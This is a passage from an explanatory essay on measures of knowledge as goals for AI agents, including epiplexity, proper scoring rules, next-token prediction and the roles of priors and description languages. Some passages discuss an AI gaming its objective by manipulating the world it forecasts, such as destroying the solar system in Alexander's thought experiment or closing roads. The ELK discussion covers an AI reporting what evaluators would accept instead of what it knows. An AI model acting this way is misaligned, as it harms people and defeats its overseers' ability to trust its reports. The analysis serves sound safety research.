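|P| + the expected value of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the surprisal that remains when P* predicts the data. In the coin example, the epiplexity is about 10 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 469.

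The same data can look structured to one observer and random to another with less computing power. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks almost purely random to any observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. For such an observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum, and its epiplexity is little more than a small constant.

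An agent rewarded for epiplexity rather than bits saved would therefore get very little reward from the encrypted stream. Before the device reveals the key, the best model the agent can run is a very short one that treats the stream as random. Afterwards, the best model is a decryption program and the key, which together might take some thousands of bits. A reward for compression progress would have given the agent 8 trillion bits. Finzi and colleagues, however, propose using epiplexity to choose training data for AI models, not as a goal for an agent.

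Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss is its average surprisal per token (a small piece of data, such as part of a word). As the network trains on more data, its loss falls along a curve. The simpler of two estimates is the area between this curve and its final level. To calculate it, researchers take the network's surprisal when it first processes each training token, subtract the finished network's surprisal on the same token, and add up the differences.

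If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens and then levels off, the area is a triangle, and its size is ½ × 1,000,000 × 6 = 3 million bits. If the data are random, the loss never falls and the area is zero. Data with a very simple pattern also give a small area because the loss drops almost at once. The estimate is large when the network keeps learning for a long time.

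The area is only a rough guide, because the difference between two upper limits needn't be an upper limit. A more rigorous estimate comes from training a student network on artificial data that a teacher network generates. At each step, the divergence between the two networks' predictions gives the number of bits needed to specify the next piece of training data to someone who already has the current student. The sum over all steps is the length of a working code for the finished student. This estimate takes two to ten times as long to compute. The area is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank the datasets tested in the same order by how much structure they contain. With either method, Finzi and colleagues choose the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within a fixed computing budget.

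Their simplest experiments use cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour at every step according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules can be specified in eight bits. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 random cells would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly, and the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving throughout training, and the data had high epiplexity. The rules behind the three datasets were equally short, and each dataset took the same amount of computing to produce.

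In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained one set of models on online chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and another set with the final position first. Working out the moves from the position requires a much better grasp of the game than the easy task of working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the position-first data were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. When both kinds of model were trained further on two new tasks, they did equally well at chess puzzles, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging how far one side was ahead.

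Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images, using a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was randomness, such as exact pixel values. Language also ranked highest when they extrapolated to a trillion tokens. This may help to explain why models trained on text transfer to a wider range of tasks than models trained on images.

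Finzi and colleagues also re-examined Adaptive Data Optimization, an earlier method that gives a language model more of whichever data it is currently learning from fastest. This is close to following compression progress. The method had outperformed ordinary sampling on seven tasks with models of 1.3 billion parameters. They found that the data it selected had higher epiplexity.

These comparisons suggest that epiplexity is a useful guide for choosing training data, but the candidates were already things that people care about. People wrote the web text, mostly about matters that concerned them, and played the chess games for enjoyment. The cellular automata are a better test of whether epiplexity leaves out trivia, and they suggest that it doesn't. An agent maximizing epiplexity could run rule 54 on ever longer rows of cells and study the results. It would find a great deal of structure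 that almost nobody has reason to care about, without needing to look at the outside world. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity doesn't take into account whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, and say it measures the amount "irrespective of its content".

Another experiment with rule 54 raises a separate problem. With a small computing budget, the best models predicted the final row directly. They probably learned more and more shortcuts, such as how certain recurring shapes move and collide, and their epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows one by one did better, probably because they had learned the simple rule. The total description became shorter and epiplexity dropped abruptly. An agent that maximised epiplexity would therefore lose reward by discovering the law behind its data, whereas compression progress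 would reward the discovery. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, because with natural data more computing usually reveals more structure.

### Predicting the next discovery

An agent can measure compression progress only after doing the work, but it has to decide beforehand what to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interestingness as the progress an agent should expect from further effort. They ask how the shortest description of the agent's existing knowledge plus a new object shrinks as programs get more time to run. A sudden drop in length counts as a discovery, which may come from a pattern within the object or from a connection to older knowledge.

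They prove that the best predictor of another drop is how recently the last one happened. They measure the gap, or stagnation length, in bits of model complexity. If a 40-bit model produced the last drop and models of up to 60 bits have brought no further improvement, the stagnation length is about 20. For a stagnation length s, the probability of another drop is roughly

2⁻ˢ, times a factor that depends on the length of the data,

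so each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance. The unspecified factor can be large for long data, which means the theorem has little force until the stagnation is long too. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although many practical curiosity methods look mainly at the size of the latest improvement.

The result also depends on what the agent assumes about the world. It might assume that data arise as if someone typed them at random, with longer strings less likely, or that someone typed a program at random and the data are its output. The formula holds under both assumptions, but the agent should expect much more progress under the second because random programs often produce patterned data. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the most complex model the agent has considered, another drop in description length is about 99 times as likely under the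 second assumption, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as great. A third assumption also makes data less likely if they take long to compute. Under it, the agent should expect practically no more progress, because any regularity would already have shown up.

The proofs involve running times far beyond any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three very different simple computers. They ran about 120 million programs on tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others to the end, about 34 million on a cellular automaton called rule 110, and about 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with only a handful of instructions. Each program had up to 100,000 steps. Comparing programs that produced the same output showed how much shorter a description could be if it was allowed more time to run. On all three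 computers, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last improvement grew. The main departure from the theory was that the third assumption was less pessimistic in practice.

An agent that looked only at this record of past progress would lose interest in an encrypted stream long before the key arrived. But an agent that built the device knows the key is coming, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber let an agent use such knowledge. They anticipate the objection that their measure ignores content, and reply that an agent can learn what to expect from different kinds of object, such as steady progress on a mathematical proof and progress that soon stops on a noisy string. By the same reasoning, it can learn to expect an enormous drop from a machine that reveals keys.

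In their account, a subject's content matters only as a clue to how much is left to learn. They describe weather and living things as an almost endless supply of regularities, and say some artificial objects are similar, including the Mandelbrot set (a fractal with ever finer detail) and the Game of Life (a two-dimensional cellular automaton). If an agent can expect as much further progress from studying a fractal as from studying biology, their measure gives it no reason to prefer biology. They also doubt that language models' estimates of what interests people would be a good substitute for this measure, because a machine may learn most from different things.

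### Human history as reference data

A formula that doesn't mention people can still take them into account through the data it uses. The LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* tried this with logical depth. The aim was to find a goal that an all-powerful optimiser could pursue without ending human history. Let u be a description of the universe at some future time and h a description of humanity's history so far. D(u) is the logical depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth given h. The post proposed maximising D(u/h) / D(u), which was meant to make the optimiser favour calculations that continue what humanity has been doing.

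The formula does nearly the opposite. Suppose a future takes 100 units of time to compute from scratch and 60 with the help of human history, so it scores 0.6. A future that human history doesn't help compute takes 100 units either way and scores higher, at 1. A follow-up, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, switches to the difference D(u) − D(u/h), which is the computing time that human history saves. The first future then scores 40 and the second 0.

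Commenters had found other faults in the original formula. One asked why the optimiser shouldn't overwrite people's brains with a machine for solving logic puzzles. The author answered that this would increase D(u), which the formula penalises. The commenter then described a universe that hides the results of a long, pointless calculation by encrypting them with human records as the key. The results would look random, and therefore shallow, until someone used the records to decrypt them and reveal their depth. The ratio would be very high, although humanity would have contributed only the key. Another commenter objected that the formula gave no reason to rank a future in which he stubs his toe below one in which he doesn't. The author replied that the aim was only to keep humanity in existence.

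The revised formula penalises the encrypted results but has its own problems. A commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* suspected that some irrelevant small-scale property, such as temperature, would dominate the score, and argued that human brains compute so inefficiently that the shortest route to almost any future state would bypass them. The formula also may not require living people. A complete archive of human history takes a very long calculation to produce from scratch but almost none to copy from h, so a universe containing the archive but nobody to read it would score very well.

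## Predictive accuracy: rewarding correct forecasts

Information gain and compression progress let the agent choose its own subjects. In a forecasting test, the designer chooses them, asking the agent about particular events and rewarding it for having assigned high probability to what happened. This is closer to how people usually test knowledge. But by choosing the questions, the designer also decides, often unintentionally, how much each truth counts.

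### Scoring a forecast

An obvious penalty, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The two best-known proper scores are

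Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = log₂ 1/(the probability given to what happened),

where p is the forecast probability of the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. These are the expected penalties for the forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain.

| Reported chance of rain | Distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
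| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A forecaster minimizes her expected Brier penalty by reporting her true belief. If she believes the probability of an event is q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of the outcome, so a forecaster scored this way tries to minimize the same quantity that Orseau's Shannon agent tries to maximize.

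Under any proper score, the best forecast is the true probability, but which of two imperfect forecasts is better can depend on the score. Suppose a river floods in one year out of 100. One forecaster puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 every year, and another puts it at 1 in 20. In the long run the first has the better Brier score, 0.0100 against 0.0115, and the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.116 bits against 0.133. The logarithmic score penalises the first forecaster heavily for having almost ruled out a flood. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the score has to suit its use, so a designer who picks one is also judging which errors matter.

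*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logarithmic score can also favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Another gets 90% right but always gives its answer 99.9%. The first has an average loss of 0.72 bits and the second 1.00, where lower is better. This ranking is defensible as a measure of knowledge, because the second model is almost certain of a falsehood one time in ten, but a user who sees only the answers would still prefer the second model.

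### The list does the weighting

Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by averaging each one's penalties over a list of cases. Every entry counts equally, so a question that appears a thousand times gets a thousand times the weight of one that appears once. A question's importance weight is therefore in effect its share of the list, even though the average looks neutral.

Suppose the list has 1,000 daily rain forecasts and one question about whether a new virus will cause a pandemic. One forecaster gives the pandemic a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. The pandemic happens, so their Brier scores on that question are 0.01 and 0.25. The second forecaster can make up the difference by averaging 0.00024 better per rain forecast, an improvement too small for anyone using the forecasts to notice.

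Public forecasting sites make this problem less visible. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and most questions on both sites are ones that somebody wanted answered. A forecaster who does well there probably knows things that matter, but only because the question writers had already left out trivial questions.

Designers are also limited to questions whose answers they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers have the same reports, which don't record sunshine, so they can't reward a correct answer about sunshine. That question has zero weight in training, however much people care about the answer.

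A forecasting score measures what an AI reports, which may differ from what it knows. Even if the AI can work out whether the sun was shining, it may have learned to report either its own best guess or whatever its evaluators would mark as correct. Both habits earn full marks on every question the developers can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about the AI's behaviour is certain to produce the honest habit, even if the feedback is never wrong.

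### Next-token prediction

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a vast amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its penalty is the average surprisal of the tokens, which is a logarithmic score that treats each token as one question. Next-token prediction is therefore an epistemic objective that developers already use on a very large scale. Strictly speaking, it rewards knowledge of text, so where most writers repeat a mistake, the model scores best by predicting the mistake.

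This objective weights a truth by how often it affects text and how much knowing it improves prediction each time. Suppose that knowing which of two drugs is safe during pregnancy saves 5 bits at each of 100 places in the training text, or 500 bits in all. If knowing where a news agency puts its commas saves a hundredth of a bit at each of 10 million places, it saves 100,000 bits in all and counts 200 times as much.

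These weights are still far better than equal ones, because people rarely write about trivial truths. But the amount written about a subject doesn't always match its importance, so the weights are too high for legal boilerplate that appears on millions of pages and too low for a rare disease that few people have described.

Frequency affects what language models learn first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer and longer sequences. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models gave to words: the frequency of the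 word, the frequency of the short sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The models could still have known much else, because the fact a reader most needs, such as the name of the right drug, may affect only a tiny share of the variance.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds a similar order in a task with right answers. Models asked to compare two entities first name the one they have seen more often, then choose by the position of the names, and only later learn to compare. This happened in models with up to 32 billion parameters. A small model whose training data had too few examples of the task never got past the first two phases.

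*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that a model's knowledge of a single fact tracks how often that fact appeared in its training data. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot some that appeared over a thousand times.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a fact's share of the training text can matter more than the number of times it appears. They mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%.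 More training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that was 20% biographies, learned almost nothing from them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so it gets the lowest average penalty by learning whatever saves the most bits per unit of capacity. Until the biographies are common enough, general patterns in the web text save more. One remedy was to discard some of the biographies at random, which made the rest appear more often, and the model learned many more of them in total. The threshold falls as models grow, and today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so they have room for much rarer facts. But whatever a model's size, the objective gives it no reason to favor a rare fact that saves lives over a trivial one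 that is slightly more common.

Averaging can also hide a crucial error. Veličković and colleagues asked models to copy a long string of zeros that ended in a single 1. As the string grew longer, the models became far less likely to copy the 1, yet their average penalty approached zero because they got all the zeros right. They prove that, for a wide class of language models, a model that is confident on one long enough string must fail this way on others.

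### Giving tokens unequal weights

Nothing forces developers to weight every token equally, and several recent methods don't. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, multiply the surprisal of each token by a weight taken from search engines' methods for finding distinctive words. Before a final rescaling that makes the average weight 1, it is

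weight = f × (1 + log((1 + N)/(1 + d))),

where f is the number of times the token occurs in its passage, N is the number of recent passages and d is the number of those that contain the token. With 128 passages, the part in brackets is 1 for a word that occurs in all of them and about 5.2 for a word that occurs in only one.

Li and colleagues wanted to stop models from reciting their training data. Across five models given a light form of further training, the longest stretch recited from a passage became 14% shorter on average, and in one model that they retrained in full it became 58% shorter. The models did about as well as before at predicting new text, summarising and answering questions. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models learned more of what matters to people.

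The weights don't always favour informative words such as "relativity" over common ones such as "the", although Li and colleagues describe them that way. If "the" occurs 12 times in a passage, each occurrence has a weight of 12, while a rare word that occurs once has a weight of 5.2. Where the formula does work as described, it favours rarity, so a serial number can outweigh the name of a disease.

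*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) compares methods that weight tokens by the model's confidence in them. One gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, another to those with high probability, and a third to those in between. These methods are meant to improve how the model learns and don't account for how much anyone needs the answer.

### Easy questions and an easier world

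An agent that picks its own questions can get a nearly perfect average score by repeatedly forecasting that the sun will rise tomorrow. A designer might respond by rewarding only improvement over a naive forecaster who predicts every event at its usual frequency, so that forecasting sunrises earns nothing. But the agent can still earn rewards for trivial questions, such as whether each pebble on a beach weighs more than the median pebble. The naive forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the agent can get a perfect score of zero by weighing the pebbles. A fixed list of questions would stop the agent from choosing trivial ones, but someone would have to decide which questions belong on it.

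Even with a fixed list, an agent that can act may improve its score by changing the answers. Scott Alexander describes an extreme case in his Astral Codex Ten essay on Musk's plan. Developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. But it has actually learned to want the greatest possible knowledge of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how much each fact interests people. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy everything in the solar system, because it can be completely confident that it knows every fact about an empty one.

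These importance weights don't protect anyone, and they may make matters worse, because the more a question matters to people, the more the agent gains by controlling the answer. Suppose a question about what the people of a city will do tomorrow has a weight of 100, a question about a pebble's position has a weight of 1, and the agent's knowledge score K is 0.6 on both. Making the pebble's position certain would add 0.4 to the total value V, while making the people's behaviour certain would add 40.

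Whether the agent gains by emptying the solar system depends on how its score counts questions about things that no longer exist. If the list of questions is fixed in advance, "Where will this person be at noon?" still has an answer after everyone is dead, and the agent knows it. If the list covers only things that exist, the average score still becomes perfect as the list shrinks. Only a total score over existing things would fall. Rewarding that total would give the agent a reason to preserve things, but also to fill the solar system with identical objects that are easy to know about.

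Alexander's thought experiment involves an AI with enormous power, but a much less powerful AI could cause a milder version of the same problem. An AI that forecasts traffic and also controls the traffic lights could improve its forecasts by keeping some roads closed. An agent rewarded for information gain would have no such motive, because it would gain no information from a world it can already predict. A designer could score only forecasts of events that the agent can't influence, such as the paths of distant comets, but for a capable agent that rule would exclude most of the questions people want answered.

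### When better predictions give worse decisions

People mostly want accurate beliefs because they expect to make better decisions with them. Researchers have tested this expectation in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to choose actions that earn reward. The prediction model is trained to be accurate rather than to earn reward, and *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the resulting problem "objective mismatch".

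Researchers trained 1,000 models to predict a cart with a pole balanced on it, and 2,400 to predict a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when accuracy was measured across the full range of situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the lowest correlation between accuracy and reward for the running robot was 0.07, or almost none.

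Lambert and colleagues then took a model that earned a reward of 176 on the balancing task and searched for small changes that would reduce the reward without making the predictions less accurate. They altered only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data rose slightly. The altered model led to much the same plan as the original except at one moment, and that difference was enough to lower the reward. Because they searched for a bad case, the experiment shows that such models exist but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

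An early method gave prediction errors less weight the further they lay from the course an expert would take. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good course beforehand. Later methods weight errors by their effect on the expected reward. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning. A model that was accurate about everything would be good enough for any plan, but no model of limited size can be accurate about everything, and a plan needs accuracy only where it affects the outcome.

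The problem persists, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the field's limitations. Yu and colleagues find that researchers who build video-generating world models for robots have run into it again, often without using the earlier solutions. Among roughly forty works that use such models for decisions or training, Yu and colleagues find essentially none that measured how far a planner could exploit the model's mistakes.

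*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of these video models. An overall score for video quality correlated at 0.825 with people's judgements, 0.600 with a model's usefulness for producing training data, and 0.360 with its success at planning a robot's actions. The last two tests covered only six models and two tasks, so those figures are very uncertain. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between two methods whose models were about equally accurate. Planning ahead with the model improved one method on nearly all tasks and consistently made the other worse.

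Weighting errors by their effect on reward has a drawback too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that researchers who studied MuZero, a game-playing system that learns only what it needs for its decisions, found in 2025 that such models become unreliable when circumstances change. Yu and colleagues note that the more plans and goals a model has to serve, the less it can leave out. All these methods also need a reward to determine which errors matter. An agent whose only goal is accurate prediction has no such reward, so a designer who wanted to weight its errors this way would have to start from the decisions people face.

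## The same discoveries ranked by each measure

The measures described so far can rank the same discoveries very differently. Suppose an AI has time for only one of these:

- **A:** read the results of 1,000 flips of a coin that it knows to be fair
- **B:** obtain the 128-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator that it knows, when it has already stored a million bits of the generator's output
- **C:** weigh 10,000 pebbles, each equally likely to be over or under 5 grams
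- **D:** run a trial of a new drug, which will move its credence (degree of belief) that the drug works from 50% to either 95% or 5%

The table assumes that the AI has limited computing power. The last column shows how far the AI's total Brier penalty should fall if it has to answer one yes-or-no question about each flip, each bit of the seed, each pebble and the drug.

| Discovery | Surprisal (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Compression progress (bits) | Gain in quadratic (Brier) score |
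|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin flips | 1,000 | 0 or 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| B: seed | 128 | 128 | 999,872 | 32 |
| C: pebbles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| D: drug trial | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.2025 |

The flips, the bits of the seed and the pebbles are all even chances, so each has a surprisal of 1 bit. A forecast of 50% has a Brier penalty of 0.25, which falls to zero once the AI knows the answer. Only the seed shortens anything the AI has stored, because its 128 bits replace a million.

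The two results of the drug trial are also equally likely, because the AI's current credence of 50% must equal its expected credence after the trial. Either result therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit. The AI will still have 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the drug works, so its information gain is 0.71 bits. Its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The drug trial never ranks first, although most people would choose it. The pebbles rank first in three columns and the seed in the other. The drug trial's highest rank is third, for information gain, and only if the coin flips count as zero.

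These figures are less neutral than they seem. None of them depends on what anyone cares about, but knowledge is objective only "up to a choice of model class and prior", as Aslanides writes, crediting Orseau. Those two choices can change the whole ranking, as can the description language, the limit on computing power and the way of counting truths.

### What the hypotheses cover

The information gain from the coin flips depends on the model class. If the hypotheses are only about how often the coin lands heads, the AI already knows the answer and learns nothing. If every possible sequence of 1,000 results is a separate hypothesis, it gains 1,000 bits. The coin has already landed, so the results are as fixed as the weights of the pebbles, and in both cases the AI starts with independent, even chances. A designer who counts the pebbles as knowledge and the flips as noise is therefore making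 a judgment that doesn't follow from information theory.

The table shows the information gain, in bits, under three model classes.

| What the hypotheses specify | A: flips | B: seed | C: pebbles | D: drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the AI could observe | 1,000 | 128 | 10,000 | 1 |
| The coin's bias, the seed, each pebble's weight and whether the drug works | 0 | 128 | 10,000 | 0.71 |
| The coin's bias, the generator's method, the share of heavy pebbles and whether the drug works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

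In the top row, the trial's result is one of the facts to be learned, so it gets the full bit. In the bottom row, the AI already knows everything except whether the drug works, so that discovery now ranks first. But a model class limited to general facts is still a poor guide to importance. It would give a full bit for learning whether a river or a glacier left the pebbles on the beach, and nothing for learning which of two bottles holds an antidote, because a fact that isn't part of any hypothesis has an importance weight of zero.

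Aslanides's maze experiments show how much the model class can affect behaviour. He ran each knowledge-seeking agent with two model classes. In the narrow one, the agent knew the maze's layout and had 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be. In the broad one, which produced the results described earlier, the agent was unsure what each tile contained. After 200 steps, the agents had visited the following average shares of the reachable tiles.

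| Agent | Narrow model class | Broad model class |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Shannon | 65.9% | 72.7% |

With the narrow class, the Kullback-Leibler agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action then had zero value, so it wandered at random. If it found the dispenser early by luck, it could leave much of the maze unvisited, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points. With the broad class, finding the dispenser gave the agent no information about the other tiles, so it kept exploring, and the standard deviation was only 0.9 points.

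Switching to the narrow class reduced the Kullback-Leibler agent's exploration by 21.6 percentage points. When both agents had the broad class, the Square agent, which has a worse goal, explored only 11.9 points less than the Kullback-Leibler agent, so it still explored more than the Kullback-Leibler agent did with the narrow class. The Kullback-Leibler agent with the narrow class didn't fail by its own standard, though, because once it had found the dispenser, there was nothing left to learn within its hypotheses.

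A designer cannot avoid the choice by including every possible hypothesis. Aslanides and colleagues point out that this is infeasible even for small mazes, because a 6-by-6 grid with only two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts. Even unlimited memory would not be enough, according to an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Solomonoff induction*. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the program gave a probability of no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never learns to predict it. Any agent that a computer can run must therefore miss some computable patterns, and its designer influences which ones.

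### Starting beliefs

The AI's prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any evidence, also affects the ranking. If the AI begins 99% sure that the drug works, the same trial has an expected information gain of only 0.04 bits, about a nineteenth of the earlier figure. An AI with confident beliefs about medicine and even odds about pebbles therefore has even more reason to weigh pebbles, whether or not its confidence is justified.

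The usual reply is that enough evidence will correct a bad prior. Sterkenburg gives a precise version for an agent that only makes predictions. If the agent starts with credence b in a hypothesis, its total surprisal will be at most log₂(1/b) bits higher than if it had believed the hypothesis from the start. For a starting credence of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits. This hardly matters over a million observations, but it can matter a great deal for a question that comes up only once or twice, as many important questions do.

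The reply is weaker still for an agent that chooses its own actions, because it may never collect the evidence that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent. For any routine a computer could follow, they construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it as long as AIXI expects more than some small minimum of reward from doing so. The prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the routine but never gives any reward again once it stops. While AIXI keeps to the routine, nothing it observes can distinguish this world from an ordinary one.

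Aslanides built a small version in which the agent assigned a high probability to the tiles next to it being traps. A trap would lose it 5 points per step forever, while waiting lost it only 1 point per step. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation, although there were no traps.

That agent pursued points, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent in the same corner would probably step out, since it could learn nothing by waiting. But the Kullback-Leibler agent also avoids traps that would end its learning. If it had 10,000 pebbles to weigh in its corner, and the rest of the world was probably such a trap according to its prior, it would have good reason to stay with the pebbles. Orseau and colleagues designed this agent to work with any countable set of hypotheses and any prior, so the designer still has to choose the prior.

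### The description language

Theorists often derive the prior from program length. Solomonoff's prior, which AIXI uses, roughly halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. The programming language, or reference machine, therefore affects the agent's beliefs as well as its compression progress.

A change of language can alter the length of a shortest program only up to a fixed limit, but Sterkenburg explains that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If someone picks two languages and then collects more and more data, the two description lengths per symbol converge. But if they pick the languages after collecting the data, the lengths can differ by any amount. For example, a designer could invent a language with a single command that prints the weights of 10,000 particular pebbles. Sterkenburg adds that a description is simple only relative to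 a way of measuring length, just as an event is probable only relative to a probability distribution.

The language matters most when data are scarce. Noticing the bias of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten saved 521 bits over 1,000 tosses, after subtracting the 10 bits needed to describe the bias. If the description took 600 bits in another language, the agent would get no credit for noticing the bias. Over 10,000 tosses, it would save 4,710 bits even in that language. The choice of language will hardly affect the credit for finding a pattern that runs through a million pebbles, but it could determine whether an agent gets any credit for finding one in the records of 40 patients with a rare disease.

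*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) agrees that the choice of language matters for short sequences and suggests putting prior knowledge in front of the data. In the extreme case, that would be all scientific knowledge, so any new data would extend a very long sequence whose continuation hardly depends on the language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine. People could still write programs in their favourite languages, because the interpreters for those languages would belong to a separate stock of background knowledge. The paper argues that the choice of machine then matters little, as long as the machine is a good one.

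Both are sensible ways to make predictions less arbitrary, but they make the length of a description depend on what people already know and have written down. People write mostly about what interests them, so the repaired measure depends partly on human interests, although it still doesn't rank the discovery of a cure above a fact about a pebble.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that eventual agreement between languages does not justify ignoring the choice between a natural machine and a "gruesome" one. It adds that real systems can only approximate the ideal, and that different approximations may keep disagreeing however much data they receive. Leike and Hutter's results show that even a small difference between machines can be harmful for agents that act. If the minimum in their proof is a thousandth of the highest possible reward, the machine that traps AIXI in its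 routine needs at most 10 extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary machine.

Attempts to identify a natural machine have not succeeded. In a 2010 attempt described by Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller supposed that machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely. He looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines come up most often, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over machines instead of picking one. It proves that if the average includes every universal machine, the method yields the same class of priors as before. The designer still has to choose how much weight each machine gets.

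### Computing power

All the figures for the seed depend on how much the AI can compute. The stored output almost certainly fits only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so an AI with unlimited computing power could find the seed from that output alone, and every figure in the row would be zero.

Shannon's measure ignores computing limits, so by that measure a generator's output contains only as much information as its seed, as Finzi and colleagues point out. The seed here is 128 bits.

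The seed's value also depends on whether the designer limits the time a description takes to run or the time spent finding it. Finzi and colleagues note that even if only fast programs count as descriptions, the shortest description of the output is still little longer than the seed, because the generator is a short, fast program. An AI scored against that ideal description would gain almost nothing from obtaining the seed, even though it lacks the time to find the description itself. If the AI is instead scored on the best description it has actually found, obtaining the seed adds 999,872 bits to its score.

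The drug trial's score could also depend on computing power. If the chemistry and biology that the AI already knows determine whether the drug works, an AI with enough computing power could work this out without a trial. The trial would then score zero on every measure, although it would be just as useful to doctors who couldn't do the calculation.

### Counting truths

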